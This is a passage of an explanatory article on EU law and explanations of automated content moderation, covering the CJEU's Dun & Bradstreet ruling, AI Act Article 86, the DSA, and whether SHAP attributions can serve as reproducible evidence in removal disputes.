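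The Court also suggested a simpler explanation that a national court could find sufficient in a case like this one. The company could say how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. For the removed comment, the platform could write, "If you had written 'neighbours' instead of 'parasites', the score would have been 0.04 and your comment would have stayed up." The platform can establish this by running the classifier once more on the changed comment.

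In moderation, such an explanation can be accurate but give the user no information about the rule. For example, misspelling "parasites" might also bring the score below the threshold.

Companies cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling the information a trade secret. They have to give the allegedly protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court has to settle the dispute, so the Court did not decide what this customer should receive.

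### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, but it does not normally cover moderation. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk, text as of 27 July 2026), the right applies to decisions that a company or authority bases on certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

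Compliance Kit's *High-Risk AI (Annex III)* lists the annex's eight areas as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Content moderation is not among them, so a platform's system could come under Article 86 only if it also fell into a listed area, for example by identifying people biometrically.

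It is less clear when the right starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, and the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. An ordinary hate speech classifier falls outside Article 86 whether or not the postponement extends to that article.

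An attribution would be a poor fit for this right anyway. Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. SHAP estimates how much each word contributed to the system's output, but it does not show whether an official followed that output, ignored it or never saw it.

### Opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that methods such as SHAP are unsuitable for meeting legal duties to explain. A developer debugging a classifier wants an accurate explanation. In a dispute over a removal, the platform produces the explanation even though it wants the removal to stand and the user wants it reversed.

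Bordt and colleagues base their argument on the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations. Several methods and settings may be technically defensible and still give different answers. For example, changing the baseline can change which word ranks highest. The platform chooses the method and settings, and the user has no correct explanation to compare with the result. Explanations can also be made to mislead. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot resolve this conflict between platform and user, and that lawmakers should ask what a duty to explain is meant to achieve, because other measures may achieve it better.

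Platforms also have a legitimate reason to withhold details. Google warns that exposing how moderation works would help serious and repeat offenders get around it. An outsider can't easily tell whether a vague explanation comes from this concern or from a wish to avoid criticism.

The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is that courts regularly use evidence from parties who want to win, and let the other side or an independent expert test it. A regulator could fix the explanation method and its settings before any dispute, and an expert could then run the method on a preserved copy of the classifier. This would take most of the choices away from the platform. The procedure for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet* shows that a court or authority can examine confidential material without giving all of it to the user.

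The reply works only if someone independent can run the classifier. An expert with that access can also replace a word and see whether the comment stays up, which answers many questions more directly than SHAP does.

Bordt and colleagues' objection still holds for a user who receives a heatmap with a removal notice and has no access to the model. A statement of reasons is more useful to this user, who can compare the comment with the rule and dispute the platform's interpretation without knowing how the classifier works. The user still has to trust the platform on some points, such as whether a moderator read the comment.

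### Attributions as evidence

A dispute body deciding whether "Immigrants are parasites" breaks a policy can read the comment and the policy, so SHAP values add little. They become relevant when the complaint is about how the platform reached its decision, for example when a user claims that the classifier penalises words for a religious group or that the notice did not give the real reason. SHAP values could also be evidence of whether the platform enforced its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, as Article 14 of the DSA requires.

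An outsider would have to be able to reproduce the values. For the removed comment, the platform could keep the following record:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that scored the comment, with a preserved copy, and the threshold of 0.95 |
| Input | The text as the model received it, plus any account data |
| Method | SHAP, the software version and any grouping of words |
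| Baseline | Three mask tokens, with a score of 0.05 |
| Unit | Probability |
| Runs | All eight combinations of words, so there is no sampling error |
| Direct test | "Immigrants are neighbours" scores 0.04 |

For a Grad-CAM heatmap, the record would also need to include the layer, how negative values were treated, and the maximum before scaling. For both methods, it is essential to record the model version. If the platform retrains its classifier between the removal and the hearing, an explanation of the new version does little to explain the old decision.

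A longer comment requires sampling, so the expert should repeat the calculation. For example, using 20 random seeds with each of three reasonable placeholders for masked words would give 60 sets of values. If "parasites" ranks first in all of them, the finding does not depend on chance or on one placeholder. If it ranks first in only 35, the expert should report that the method does not reliably identify a leading word. Even if the runs agree, they would not prove that the word was decisive, so the record also includes a direct test.

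Someone appealing a removal also needs to know how often the classifier's flags are wrong, preferably for similar posts in the same language. Overall accuracy does not show this. Dhara and Sheth's classifier was 94% accurate, yet more than a third of its flags were wrong. Article 15 of the DSA requires reports to include accuracy indicators and a possible error rate. It does not itself define these measures, although the European Commission may prescribe templates for the reports.

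The EDPB points out that even a low error rate can produce many errors on a very large platform. EDRi (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the board's emphasis on error rates. If 1% of TikTok's 153 million automated removals in a quarter were wrong, about 1.5 million videos would be affected. Such a figure can show that a moderation system has a problem, but not that a particular removal was wrong.

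The explanation method needs its own error rate. An expert could take 200 comments that were removed in the past and apply the word-removal test suggested earlier for Dhara and Sheth's false positives. If deleting the top-ranked word brings the score below the threshold for 170 of them, the success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 90%. The expert would compare this with the rate for deleting a random word. Some of the 30 failures might be comments with several insults, where deleting one leaves the score above the threshold.

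It is unclear whether any court or dispute body has relied on SHAP values or a Grad-CAM heatmap in a moderation case. *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned credit scoring, and the expert there wanted the values from the scoring formula itself. Lack of access to the classifier would be an obstacle in many moderation disputes. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, but Article 21 of the DSA gives dispute bodies no express power to make a platform hand over its model. Outsiders are therefore more likely to be able to reproduce attributions in a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit than in an out-of-court dispute.
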